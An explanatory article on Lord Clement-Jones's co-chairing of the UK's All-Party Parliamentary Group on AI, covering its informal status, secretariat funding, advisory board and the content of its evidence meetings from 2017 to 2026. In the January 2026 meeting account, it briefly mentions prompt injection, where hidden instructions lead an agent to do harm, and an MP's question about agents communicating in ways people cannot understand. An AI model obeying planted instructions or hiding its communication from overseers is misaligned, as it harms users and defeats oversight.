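# Lord Clement-Jones as co-chair of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence

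## The group, its funding and Clement-Jones's place in it

Tim Clement-Jones is a Liberal Democrat life peer in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Since 2017 he has co-chaired the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI), an informal group of MPs and peers who meet to hear evidence about AI from companies, academics, regulators and campaigners. The other co-chair has always been an MP, the Conservative Stephen Metcalfe until the 2024 general election and Labour's Allison Gardner after it.

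Clement-Jones became the Liberal Democrats' Lords spokesman on digital matters on 9 June 2017 and moved to the wider brief of science, innovation and technology in February 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page for him. He also chaired the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence from 29 June 2017 to 13 March 2018, so for more than half of the APPG AI's first year he was leading both groups while speaking for his party on digital matters. In 2023 he sat on another Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems.

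### A group without official status

The two bodies shared little beyond their subject. One or both Houses formally appoint a select committee and choose its members, and parliamentary officials staff it. The committee can formally call for witnesses and papers, and the government undertakes to answer its reports, normally within two months.

MPs and peers with a shared interest set up an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) and enter it in Parliament's Register of APPGs, which lists each group's officers and the outside benefits it receives. Parliament supplies no clerks or budget, so an outside organisation often acts as the group's secretariat. An APPG can only invite witnesses, and ministers are free to ignore whatever it publishes. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* (2024), a web page that reproduces the AI group's register entry, includes the standard warning that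 APPGs have "no official status within Parliament".

In its programme for 2026–27, APPG AI describes itself as the "only permanent, authoritative voice" within Parliament on all AI-related matters. The word "only" is odd, since Parliament's standing committees on science and on communications also take up AI. It is defensible in a narrow sense, because the Lords committee of 2017–18 and the later one on weapons both finished their work and closed, while the group carried on.

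"Permanent" is a weaker description, because APPGs lapse when Parliament dissolves for an election and their members have to form them again afterwards. Between elections, a group has to hold an annual general meeting by a set deadline to stay on the register. *APPG Register Changes* (2026), by the civic technology charity mySociety, counts 21 groups that dropped out between 12 January and 23 February 2026. The AI group held its meeting on 26 January, about four weeks before its deadline. Nothing in the group's constitution makes it "authoritative", so any authority it has must come from the quality of its evidence and the people who listen to it.

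### Founding, officers and the title of co-chair

The group's secretariat is the Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank. Its *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* page traces the group to an extraordinary general meeting in 2016 and dates its start to January 2017. The register entry followed on 29 March 2017. King's College London's *King's staff and students part of All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* names Metcalfe and Clement-Jones as the new group's co-chairs and lists its early topics as Britain's strengths in AI, employment, standards and regulation, data, and public engagement. The group's stated purpose has changed little, and its programme for 2023–24 still aimed to bring evidence, use cases and "future policy scenarios" into Parliament (APPG AI, 2023).

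Metcalfe left the Commons at the 2024 election. The group held a general meeting on 21 October that year, and a brochure dated two days later lists Gardner and Clement-Jones as co-chairs (APPG AI, 2024). Clement-Jones is therefore the only co-chair who has served under both Conservative and Labour governments. The Big Innovation Centre has been involved with the group for as long as he has.

The two co-chairs are not quite equals on paper, because each group on the register must have an MP as its registered contact, who answers to Parliament for the group's compliance with the rules. Parallel Parliament's copy of the register lists Metcalfe as "Chair & Registered Contact". By June 2025, the contact address was Gardner's, according to mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2025).

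Clement-Jones's registered title is less certain, but it is probably "Co-Chair", which the group itself has called him throughout. Parallel Parliament's page gives the number of current officers as four but shows only three: Metcalfe and two vice-chairs, Labour's Dawn Butler and the Conservative Dean Russell. Clement-Jones is missing from both that display and the list of former officers, so he is very probably the fourth. The register has used "Co-Chair" for a peer in a similar position. At the start of 2026, Baroness Fookes was "Co-Chair" of the gardening and horticulture group beside an MP, Valerie Vaz, who was "Chair & Registered Contact". After Vaz gave up the post, the group had no registered contact until another MP took it on, as mySociety's *APPG Register Changes* (2026) records.

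The short list of officers is recent. On 13 December 2023 fifteen officers, thirteen of them vice-chairs, left the group's register entry. They came from the Conservative, Labour, Scottish National and Liberal Democrat parties and the unaligned benches of the Lords, and included the Bishop of Oxford. They left the list because of new rules for APPGs, which the House of Commons approved in July 2023 and which came into force that October. The rules limited each group to four officers, at least two of them MPs, so that a few people would be clearly responsible for it in place of a long list of supporters with titles. They also limited how many groups an MP could be an officer of, and barred foreign governments from providing or paying for a secretariat.

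Butler and Russell joined as vice-chairs in January 2024. Some former officers stayed on as ordinary members, and Sir Mark Hendrick, Viscount Stansgate, Lord Janvrin, Baroness Kramer and Baroness McGregor-Smith are still among the 30 MPs and 13 peers listed in the programme for 2026–27. The programme names Butler and the Conservative Lord Ranger of Northwood as vice-chairs alongside the two co-chairs. It also lists two other peers, Lord Taylor of Warwick and Baroness Uddin, as "honorary" vice-chairs, who presumably do not count towards the limit of four officers.

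Clement-Jones was one of well over a dozen officers of the group before December 2023 and has been one of four since then. Of the four in office in June 2026, he was the only one who had been an officer since the group began.

### Who pays for the secretariat

The Big Innovation Centre delivers the group's programme, produces its publications, handles "advocacy and outreach" and manages relations with partners. Its chief executive, Birgitte Andersen, leads the work. The planned programme for 2026–27 includes six round-table evidence sessions, four advisory board meetings and special briefings.

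Supporters pay the Big Innovation Centre, a think tank, rather than the group itself. The Centre supplies the group with staff and services, and this is recorded in the register as a benefit in kind from the Centre. Parallel Parliament's page shows no direct financial benefits. The table lists the supporters that have appeared in the register, with the first four rows taken from Parallel Parliament and the last two from mySociety.

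| Period beginning | Organisations named as paying the Big Innovation Centre |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| January 2020 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution, CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger Group, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
| January 2021 and January 2022 | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
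| January 2023 and January 2024 | British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| October 2024 | AMI Limited, British Standards Institution, Brunel University London, BT, Capgemini, Centre for the Governance of AI, CMS, Cognizant, Deloitte, Duolingo, EY, Favom, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Innovate UK, Osborne Clarke, Queen Mary University of London, Santander, Uptitude, WindWorkX |
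| January 2026 | None named |

Deloitte appears in every list of backers that gives names. So, in effect, does the law firm Olswang, which became part of CMS in 2017. For most of the group's life, its backers have mostly been accountants, consultants and lawyers who advise other organisations on technology, rather than companies that build AI models. Microsoft and Oracle appear only in 2020, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic never appear. The list of October 2024 was the longest and most varied, with 14 companies among its 19 names. One of the other five was Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, so public money helped fund the group for a year, although part of the group's purpose is to question public policy.

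Parallel Parliament's page shows no values for the earlier years. For the year from 21 October 2024, mySociety gives a registered value of between £90,001 and £91,500. The register records estimates in bands of £1,500. Policy Connect's *APHG agm result form 2026* (2026), a form for the parliamentary health group, explains that the estimate covers the value of the staff time a secretariat donates over the reporting year. The figure is therefore not the sum of the 19 supporting organisations' payments, which could be more or less than £90,000.

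The amount is not unusual for a well-supported APPG. The health group's figure was just over £100,000 for 2025–26, and the assistive technology group registered about £120,000.

The latest entry records a smaller benefit in less detail. The 2024–25 benefit was no longer on the register by 23 February 2026, and nothing had replaced it. On 30 March the group registered a new one, worth £49,501 to £51,000, for the period from 26 January to 20 October 2026. That is equivalent to about £68,000 over a full year, roughly a quarter less than before. The entry describes the benefit only as "Secretariat" and gives the Big Innovation Centre as its source, without naming any organisation behind it. mySociety's comparisons for mid-May and 29 June show no change to the entry.

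The entry does not show whether the think tank now covers the cost from its own funds, in which case there is no payer to name, or whether supporters still contribute as they did in 2024–25. The group's entries that began in July 2017, 2018 and 2019 named no payers either. The APPG on data centres also began 2026 with an entry that read simply "Secretariat", but in May it amended the entry to show that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying the communications firm that runs the group.

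### The advisory board

Any influence supporters may have would come mainly through the advisory board. The Big Innovation Centre says the board gives feedback, shapes strategy with the parliamentary officers and offers "direction for the group's initiatives". The board meets quarterly. One of its 2026 meetings was on 9 March, the same day as an evidence session on AI Growth Zones, which are areas the government has chosen for data centres and related investment.

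In June 2026 the board had 20 members, 13 of them from companies. The company members included Meta's director of public policy for northern Europe and representatives of BT, Santander, Capgemini, Cognizant and Deloitte. Brunel, Queen Mary, Sheffield and Surrey universities each had a seat, as did the British Standards Institution. The other two members came from organisations concerned about the risks of advanced AI: the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for much tighter control of the most powerful systems.

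Still, the group's payers and board members have largely overlapped. At least 17 of the 19 organisations that paid in 2024–25 also appear on an undated list of board members on the secretariat's website. Of the 20 organisations on the board in June 2026, 13 had paid in 2024–25. Meta and the Future of Life Institute were not among those 13, and the 2026 register entry lists no contributors by name, so it does not show whether either contributes now.

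### Does the money buy access or influence?

In 2022 the Commons Committee on Standards, whose inquiry led to the 2023 rules, warned that commercial interests and foreign governments could use APPGs to gain access to parliamentarians and influence over them. The warning was about APPGs in general, and how far it applies to the AI group depends on what the group's supporters get.

Industry partners certainly get access, because the secretariat advertises it. The Big Innovation Centre's page invites them to express an interest and offers "a unique opportunity to impact" markets, business models and the regulatory landscape "for years to come". Paying associates receive invitations before the public does. Receptions, often on the terrace at Parliament, bring together around 200 senior guests. A membership leaflet from APPG AI (2021) also listed an "Opportunity to Impact" the political and regulatory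 future among the attractions. Universities have adopted similar language. University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board* presents a seat on the board as a way to shape policy. These promises of influence fit poorly with the 2026–27 programme, which offers Parliament "impartial, evidence-based insights". Some of the language is surely salesmanship, since a think tank that depends on partnerships has good reason to exaggerate what they can achieve.

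Funders' influence over what parliamentarians hear is harder to establish, but there is at least one uncomfortable example. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) reports on a meeting on 5 June 2025 at which Clement-Jones spoke, as did John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection in the UK. Four people then gave evidence, from Deloitte, Osborne Clarke, Santander and North Yorkshire Council. The first three organisations were paying the secretariat that year and have a commercial interest in how the regulator treats AI. No campaign group or academic was on the panel to argue for stricter enforcement.

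Other panels relied less on supporters. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) took evidence from Yann LeCun, the machine-learning pioneer, now of AMI Labs and New York University; Viv Kendon of Strathclyde; Mihaela van der Schaar of Cambridge; and two companies, the software firm IFS, which has a board seat, and Osborne Clarke, a paying supporter until 2025. Two meetings out of dozens are too few to establish how often supporters give evidence, but they do show that a supporter has a good chance of being heard and that the secretariat can fill a panel largely with supporters when it chooses.

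The group's defenders can cite the Big Innovation Centre's statement that it and the APPGs it serves have "always adhered to anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines", though the Centre does not specify which guidelines or who checks. The mixed board is a stronger defence, because academics and AI safety organisations have seats beside the companies, but companies still hold nearly two thirds of the seats. Defenders can also point out that MPs and peers, who owe the supporters nothing, chair the meetings.

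For some years, disclosure was the strongest reply to questions about the group's funding. Anyone who wondered about the June 2025 privacy panel could find Deloitte, Osborne Clarke and Santander named in the register. For a panel held in spring 2026, they would find only the Big Innovation Centre.

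## How an evidence meeting becomes a report

APPG AI's 2026–27 programme, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, provides for six evidence sessions a year, but its calendar lists seven for 2026. That count excludes joint events, such as a meeting on fusion energy in April and a breakfast with four digital regulators in June. All four advisory board meetings that year are on the same days as evidence sessions.

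### Choosing the topic, the questions and the speakers

APPG AI's 2023–24 prospectus describes advisory board meetings as a place to "co-set strategy on topics". The officers and the secretariat organise the evidence sessions. The secretariat publishes each session's title and a list of questions in advance, though plans can change. An earlier calendar from the Big Innovation Centre gave the January 2026 session the title "AI NEXT" and scheduled autonomous vehicles for March. AI Growth Zones later took the March date, and autonomous vehicles moved to October.

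Speakers come by invitation. The secretariat finds them, and the prospectus lists this work among the things sponsorship pays for. Audience members can register with the Big Innovation Centre, but some are personally invited. St Edmund's College, Cambridge, reported that one of its fellows, Maria Burke, was personally invited to the January 2026 meeting.

### From the committee room to the brief

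A co-chair or another parliamentarian chairs the session in Parliament. A meeting with an outside speaker counts as formal under the rules in the Committee on Standards' *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), so the group must advertise it at least a week ahead, and at least five MPs or peers must attend. Speakers give short prepared talks and take questions.

The secretariat's rapporteur then writes the parliamentary brief, which combines transcripts of the talks with the rapporteur's summary and recommendations. The Big Innovation Centre publishes the brief on the APPG AI Pavilion, the group's online platform, and in its own media centre, and shares it with policymakers.

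Recordings also go on the Pavilion, where the archive starts in 2017. In 2023–24 the group planned to publish each recording online about two weeks after the meeting. The Centre now describes the reports, calendar and membership lists as public but offers the video archive as a benefit for associates, so readers may have to join to check a brief against the recording.

### The horizon-scanning meeting of 26 January 2026

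APPG AI's brief, published in February, confirms that the meeting took place on 26 January 2026 in Committee Room 1 of the House of Lords, and gives the time as 5pm to 7pm. The van der Schaar Lab's event notice, *Emerging AI Horizon Scanning*, gives a 5:30pm start. Photographs in the brief show six parliamentarians, including both co-chairs. Birgitte Andersen of the Big Innovation Centre was the rapporteur.

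Yann LeCun spoke by video link. He had stepped down as Meta's chief AI scientist about a month earlier and was starting AMI Labs (a different company from AMI Limited, one of the group's past supporters). He warned against predicting the future of AI from today's large language models, which work mainly with text. He expected a new kind of system to learn from video, sensors and other data about the physical world, and to be as versatile with that data as current models are with language.

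His main political worry was that a few American or Chinese companies could control the public's information if AI assistants come to select most of what people read and hear. He wanted other governments to support open AI platforms that anyone could adapt. Each country could keep its own data and still help train a shared model.

Viv Kendon, a quantum physicist at Strathclyde, gave a cautious assessment of what quantum computing might do for AI. She compared the field's progress to that of ordinary computing in the 1980s and saw little evidence of a real advantage in AI applications. It might speed up training, and related devices that compute with light might save energy. Even in ten years, she said, quantum computers would not handle large volumes of data, so they would work alongside supercomputers rather than replace them. She asked for money for data storage, skilled people and research,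 and acknowledged her own interest in research funding.

The next two speakers focused on AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal. Mihaela van der Schaar, who works on machine learning and medicine at Cambridge, argued that most hospital AI identifies patients at risk but leaves staff to decide what to do. An agent could compare treating a patient now with waiting, using a "digital twin", a simulation of the patient and the care available. She wanted the NHS to become a testbed for such systems, and researchers to use them when designing clinical trials. She also wanted regulators to monitor medical AI as it learns, instead of approving a fixed version once.

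Bob De Caux, chief AI officer at the business software company IFS, described agents that companies already use, mostly under supervision, to draft documents, coordinate tasks and assist maintenance engineers. He wanted each agent to have restricted access and a complete audit trail, and to recommend an action rather than take it when information is missing. He thought the main new security risk was prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in something an agent reads lead it to do harm. He proposed a named operator for every high-impact agent and compulsory incident reporting.

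Mark Taylor, a partner at the law firm Osborne Clarke, spoke about synthetic data, which is generated to imitate the statistical patterns of real records. It can help where privacy law limits the use of real data, or where real examples are rare or dangerous, as with car crashes. But he warned that AI trained on the output of other AI could stop reflecting reality, that some synthetic data might not be truly anonymous, and that the copyright position was unclear. He suggested that simpler legal rules for making synthetic data might be justified, whatever the law eventually allows for AI training in general.

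### Where the speakers disagreed

The brief gives an impression of broad agreement. *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the law firm CMS, gives a fuller picture of the discussion, including several exchanges that Andersen omitted. CMS has a seat on the advisory board and sent people to the meeting. Its account is selective too, and does not mention Taylor, who works for another law firm.

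The sharpest disagreement was about agents. Van der Schaar called them the next major advance for AI in health care and argued that well-designed ones would make governance easier, because people can simulate and audit their decisions. LeCun, by CMS's account, said that future AI would not take the form of agentic models because these are too difficult to control. He also thought the behaviour of many interacting agents would be hard to predict. He may have meant only agents built on language models, the type De Caux had described as typical. Even so, the brief omits this serious objection from the best-known speaker, and its first recommendation is for the UK to lead the world in deploying agents.

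The brief also says little about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. None of the five talks printed in it discusses AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field. Andersen reports that most speakers saw both as longer-term concerns. CMS attributes that view only to LeCun, who said that people mistake fluency with language for intelligence, and compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about turbojets in 1915.

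At least one MP was more worried, and asked how parliamentarians could avoid being hoodwinked and protect the human race. Another question was whether agents might communicate in ways people could not understand. Kendon thought technical standards might deal with this. Van der Schaar suggested agents might be safer if they came from different companies.

Parliamentarians also asked whether the UK should have an AI bill, probably the most useful question of the evening for lawmakers. The brief omits the question. According to CMS, LeCun would welcome a bill that sped up progress, for example through infrastructure, but thought one regulating the technology itself would do harm. De Caux preferred rules for each sector. Kendon thought it was too early for a bill, and van der Schaar wanted regulators to understand the technology first and not copy the US or the EU. Their answers give some support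 to Andersen's finding of "broad agreement" that regulation should focus on how people use AI, though the speakers had different reasons for caution.

Neither account attributes a remark or question to Clement-Jones, though the brief names and pictures him as co-chair. Both accounts omit the questioners' names, so some of the questions may well have been his.

### The questions the brief answers

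The group had set itself far more questions than it could cover. An earlier edition of the programme, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 18 questions for the January session under six headings.

| Heading in the programme | What the brief provides |
|---|---|
| Emerging trends | A general forecast of AI that acts in the physical world, with little specific to the next 12–24 months |
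| Agentic AI | A definition, examples from industry and health care, and proposals on accountability |
| AGI | A finding that it is a longer-term concern, with no answer on safety frameworks, economic effects or global oversight |
| Multimodal AI (text, images, sound and video) and synthetic data | A good account of synthetic data, but little on multimodal systems or faked content |
| Autonomous systems | Some discussion of jobs and oversight, but little on robotics |
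| Quantum technologies | A realistic account of the limits and the UK's research needs, but nothing on risks to cryptography |

Five speakers could hardly have answered all 18 questions in two hours. The brief lists seven broader questions and omits those about making AGI safe, probably partly because of the choice of speakers. Nobody on the panel specialised in the safety of advanced AI, although the Centre for the Governance of AI had a seat on the advisory board. IFS and Osborne Clarke, which also had seats, each supplied a speaker.

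### Speed and scrutiny

The format is quick. Parliamentarians could question LeCun within weeks of his leaving Meta, hear a quantum physicist correct some of the hype about her field, and have a written brief the following month. A select committee takes far longer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, began an inquiry into AI regulation in July 2025. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026) shows that it was still hearing witnesses on 21 January 2026, the week before the APPG AI meeting. Its report came out on 14 September.

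With the extra time, a committee can issue an open call for evidence, put one witness's claims to another and look for people the first witnesses would not have suggested. At the January meeting, every speaker recommended something close to their own work. LeCun was building the kind of AI he predicted, van der Schaar develops AI for medicine, and Taylor advises clients on synthetic data. Experts usually have such interests, which do not make them wrong, but the group had little opportunity to test what they said.

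De Caux, for example, argued that the organisation that deploys an agent and benefits from it should answer for the results. This position suits a company that sells software for others to deploy, and neither account of the meeting shows anyone challenging it. By contrast, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm. The government is expected to reply to that report, but not to an APPG AI brief.

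### Whose conclusions are they?

The brief prints the talks in the speakers' own words, though the transcription is rough. In LeCun's talk, "Meta" appears as "Beta". Van der Schaar's name for her proposed agents, apparently "genies", appears as "Genius", and the summary of her evidence repeats the mistake.

The findings and recommendations are best read as the secretariat's. Andersen presents five priorities for the UK as emerging from the evidence: deploying agents, treating data as infrastructure, building domestic computing capacity, governing autonomous systems, and investing in skills and institutions. Most of this has a clear source in the talks, but she did not include LeCun's main request among the five, which was for governments to support open AI platforms together. Her proposal for regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can test systems under a regulator's supervision, does not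 come from any of the printed talks. The brief does not show that the parliamentarians voted on the priorities or endorsed them.

However, the Committee on Standards requires an APPG report to state on its front cover that it is not an official publication and that its views are "those of the group". The cover should also name any outside organisation that researched or funded the report. The text of the January brief contains neither statement, so any disclaimer would have to be in a cover image. The brief does identify the Big Innovation Centre as publisher and Andersen as rapporteur, but it also describes the Centre as "appointed by the UK Parliament", which makes an informal group's arrangement sound official.

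The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015) told groups not to present themselves in ways that might lead people to confuse them with select committees. At the January meeting, van der Schaar addressed the group as "this committee".

A brief does not necessarily reflect the co-chairs' views. Andersen recommended regulating applications and outcomes rather than core technologies. But three days after the meeting, in the Lords debate *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Clement-Jones mentioned his nine years as co-chair and criticised ministers for focusing on the use of AI tools rather than their development. He said that approach "fails fundamentally when facing superintelligence".

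## What the meetings have covered since 2017 and what Clement-Jones said in them

Clement-Jones was less worried about superintelligence in the group's first year. In *Readiness for AI*, which he wrote as co-chair that July, Clement-Jones (2017) quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race and replied, "I wouldn't be so pessimistic". Most of the paper concerns more immediate problems: biased decisions on mortgages and insurance, the loss of professional skills, and low public awareness of AI.

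### The first year and the six policy areas

According to APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI* (2017), the group's seven evidence meetings that year covered the meaning of AI, moral decisions, data, business models, governance, jobs and skills, and other countries' approaches. Metcalfe chaired the first, on 20 March, according to APPG AI's *What is AI?* (2017). Clement-Jones chaired the second a week later and the fifth in September.

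The March meeting he chaired was about which decisions people should leave to machines. In APPG AI's *Ethics and Legal in AI* (2017), the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued for strict laws and said machines should never make life-and-death decisions. Ben Taylor, who ran the AI company Rainbird, wanted an audit trail and clear rules on liability. Rajinder Tumber of BAE Systems asked whether machines should copy human values at all, given how people behave. The report recommended research across disciplines, agreement on which tasks to delegate to machines, systems whose reasoning people could inspect, and a framework for liability. The group thought it needed more evidence before anyone drafted regulation.

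Clement-Jones shared Tumber's doubt. His July paper cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and sexist language from online conversations. Most of his remedies were voluntary. He thought businesses that relied heavily on algorithms should consider setting up ethics boards to check for bias and decide what AI should not do. The Royal Society had argued that each sector needed its own governance, but Clement-Jones preferred a common framework, perhaps on a "comply or explain" basis, under which a company follows a code or explains why it has not. He did think Parliament would have to legislate on who is liable when AI performs incompetently or with bias and causes damage.

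The September meeting had eight witnesses. APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017) records a warning about automated decisions from Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), then about to take effect, would let people contest a decision only if a machine had made it alone, so an organisation could escape the rule by involving a person in the process. Wachter described a German case in which a bank had refused someone credit because of an algorithm's score. The judge rejected the challenge because a human had communicated the decision, although the bank had relied entirely on the score. Wachter wanted the right to contest decisions to cover those made "solely or predominantly" by algorithms, and she wanted a binding right to an explanation.

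Speakers at the same meeting also discussed advanced AI. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said many experts thought human-level AI likely this century. He asked the government to support research into its safety and to work with other countries to avoid "reckless racing". Stephen Cave of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave accountability and bias as examples of immediate concerns, jobs and manipulation as medium-term ones, and superintelligence as a long-term one. Joanna Bryson of Bath University thought worries about a "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, were misplaced because computation takes time, space and energy. That is a good argument against unlimited intelligence, but it does not show that the limit is near human ability.

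None of the report's eight action points took up Brundage's request. They called for company ethics boards, corporate accountability, a national strategy, auditing and regulation "targeted for specific use cases". That approach to regulation was closer to the Royal Society's position than to that of Clement-Jones, who chaired the meeting.

In December the group drew the year together in its findings. APPG AI (2017) made one headline recommendation, a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, and set out six policy areas for the minister to cover:

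| Policy area | Main recommendations in December 2017 |
|---|---|
| Data | A national charter on the use and reuse of data; public services to lead in using data with AI |
| Infrastructure | Reliable digital and physical networks in every region, with a target date such as 2025 for a basic version |
| Skills | AI at every level of education; retraining in data management; better-trained computing teachers |
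| Innovation and entrepreneurship | Incentives for smaller firms to adopt AI; investment in companies rich in intellectual property |
| Trade | A specialist body to promote AI exports; a review of tax rules |
| Accountability | Organisations to answer for the algorithms they use; standard records, audits and company ethics boards |

The findings include Clement-Jones's ethics boards but not his liability law. The closest the document comes to discussing advanced AI is a proposed international forum to look ahead at the technology and its effects. David Wood (2017), in *The super-opportunities and super-risks of super-AI*, called the findings a step in the right direction but complained that the group, like most people discussing AI in public, underestimated how much might change. He also thought, rightly, that the group had paid too little attention to how fast AI might reach superintelligence,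 though he was advertising his own seminars on the subject in the same post.

APPG AI kept all six areas in 2018 and added ethics to accountability (APPG AI, 2018). One meeting that year, described in Big Innovation Centre's *AI Regulation & Ethics*, covered how to bring ethics into business decisions, who is responsible for an algorithm and which bodies could audit it. The group's 2021 membership leaflet still listed the six areas, with education and jobs now beside skills. In March 2022 the group met online to give feedback on the National AI Strategy. APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022) names the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall among the witnesses.

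### Industrial policy and AI in government

When the group met on 15 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, large language models were the new element. The official subject was industrial policy, particularly how to spread the benefits of AI to regions and industries that were missing out. Clement-Jones and Metcalfe chaired the meeting. APPG AI's *Industrial Policy & Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes an opening speech by Viscount Camrose, the UK's first Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, and evidence from five witnesses, but no address by Clement-Jones.

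Camrose said the government had invested more than £2.5 billion in AI since 2014. He wanted to regulate AI by reusing existing law where possible and adding principles specific to AI. He denied that this was "light touch" and said the aim was to avoid hasty rules that the country might regret. Zoe Webster, AI director at BT, also favoured regulation by principle, but wanted the five principles in the government's white paper to have statutory force. She warned that when AI goes wrong, the risks often pass unfairly to those further down the supply chain.

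Baroness Shields, chief executive of the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI, was more alarmed. She said that a handful of companies controlled the technology, that governments were "entirely out of the loop", and that the UK was being left behind in the debate. Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult, which supports technology start-ups, called the reaction to language models a "moral panic", though a justified one, and thought there was still "a little bit of time". He did not want the panic to distract ministers from the UK's own AI companies. Fewer than 5% of those companies worked in older industries such as manufacturing and aerospace, where many businesses could not use AI because their data was too poor.

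The other two witnesses focused on practical obstacles. Vivienne Artz, who chaired a financial-services committee on data, recommended applying existing rules to risks that AI only increases, developing new responses to new risks, and setting standards that work across borders. Priya Lakhani, founder of the education company Century Tech, wanted regional innovation hubs and a review of the school curriculum. She also complained that most companies seeking grants from Innovate UK paid professional grant writers, who took about a third of the money. The brief included this criticism even though Innovate UK was one of the group's sponsors at the time.

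The brief's first recommendation, a common regulatory framework, was closer to Clement-Jones's position in 2017 than that September's action points were. The other six covered international leadership, support for start-ups, skills, public education, compatible standards and fair access across the regions. Webster's proposal for statutory principles was not among the seven.

Before the meeting, the secretariat had surveyed the group's online community. Asked about the risks of AI in industry, 33% chose bias and discrimination, 29% job losses, 24% ethical concerns, 10% privacy and security, and 5% the difficulty of understanding AI systems. Percentages throughout the survey are consistent with 21 respondents, so 5% was probably one person. The five options did not include loss of control over AI or its use to cause mass harm.

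Clement-Jones and Gardner chaired a meeting on AI in government on 20 January 2025. By then, the emphasis had moved from encouraging adoption to managing it within government. The six witnesses in APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025) came from the technology companies Favom, Beam, Capgemini and Cognizant, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ministry of Defence. Favom, Capgemini and Cognizant were paying the secretariat that year. Again, the printed evidence does not include a speech by Clement-Jones.

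Jon Atkin, Favom's chief executive, described visiting a hospital with 1.2 million patient records on paper. Two large boxes of files there were about one six-month-old baby, and the paediatrician admitted that he could not read that much before an appointment. Atkin's company now uses AI to summarise such records, without attempting a diagnosis. He also argued that public bodies buy from familiar brands and shut out smaller firms, and mentioned that a sister company ran a procurement scheme meant to fix this. One of the brief's ten groups of recommendations calls for procurement reform to help smaller firms compete, which may well be good policy but was also in Atkin's commercial interest.

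The brief also recommended explainable systems, regular audits for bias, published results from pilot projects and training for front-line staff. Under its proposals, AI would not make final decisions on welfare or human rights, but the government would automate checks on who is eligible for benefits. Those two aims are compatible only if an official really reviews the result, which having a human in the process, as Wachter's German bank did, does not guarantee.

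### Digital responsibility and privacy

The meeting on 13 March 2025 was about the people who would have to carry out such reviews. Clement-Jones and Gardner chaired it, and the group held it with the IAPP, an international association that trains and certifies people in privacy and AI governance. The record, APPG AI's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025), is labelled a "creative transcript", so its wording may not be exact. The printed talks do not include Clement-Jones's contributions, though the IAPP's chief executive, Trevor Hughes, mentioned meeting him in London while the association was promoting its work on AI governance.

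Hughes used "digital entropy" to mean the disorder inside organisations that must obey many overlapping digital laws. He said the research firm Gartner had estimated that 10% of the world's population was under a comprehensive privacy law in January 2020, and that the IAPP's own research put the share at 82% five years later. More than half of organisations were handing AI risk to their privacy leader. Hughes wanted tens or even hundreds of thousands more trained people, a plausible need, though his association sells the training.

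Janine McKelvey, BT's general counsel for data, AI and security, said BT cannot build a separate system for each of the 180 countries whose laws affect it, so she looks for principles that cover about 80% of the requirements and then deals with the rest. She found the EU's AI Act helpful because it sorts uses of AI by risk. She thought the UK's looser approach helped innovation, but that businesses still needed some idea of what "good" looks like.

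The meeting's action points were mild: more training, clearer responsibilities within organisations and more cooperation between regulators. In the discussion afterwards, someone asked the harder question of whether the UK needed a statutory duty to govern AI and who should enforce it, especially in health care and public services. The brief doesn't name the person or record an answer.

Clement-Jones's own views are much clearer in APPG AI's report of the breakfast on 5 June 2025 at which the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, launched a strategy on AI and biometrics. His address runs to about two pages, and its main argument is about public trust. He said that privacy "is not a barrier, it is an enabler", because people will not accept AI for long if they think organisations are misusing their data. He also said that innovation should not come at the expense of individual rights or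 democratic values.

He was most specific about biometrics, the use of faces and other physical characteristics to identify people. He listed border control, policing, recruitment, age checks and cashless payments as growing uses, and said they raised serious concerns about proportionality, accuracy and public acceptance. On data protection, he argued that businesses needed legal clarity as much as the public needed protection. He wanted regulators, industry, Parliament and civil society to work together on "adaptive frameworks" built on ethical principles, and to get governance right "before it's too late".

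In this speech of welcome at a regulator's launch, Clement-Jones left the difficult choices open. He did not say whether police use of facial recognition needed a new law, or what an adaptive framework would require of a company. He did not discuss automated decisions as such, but Edwards promised a statutory code of practice on AI and clearer expectations for automated decisions in recruitment and public services. Edwards also promised scrutiny of how developers train large AI models and of whether police use facial recognition fairly.

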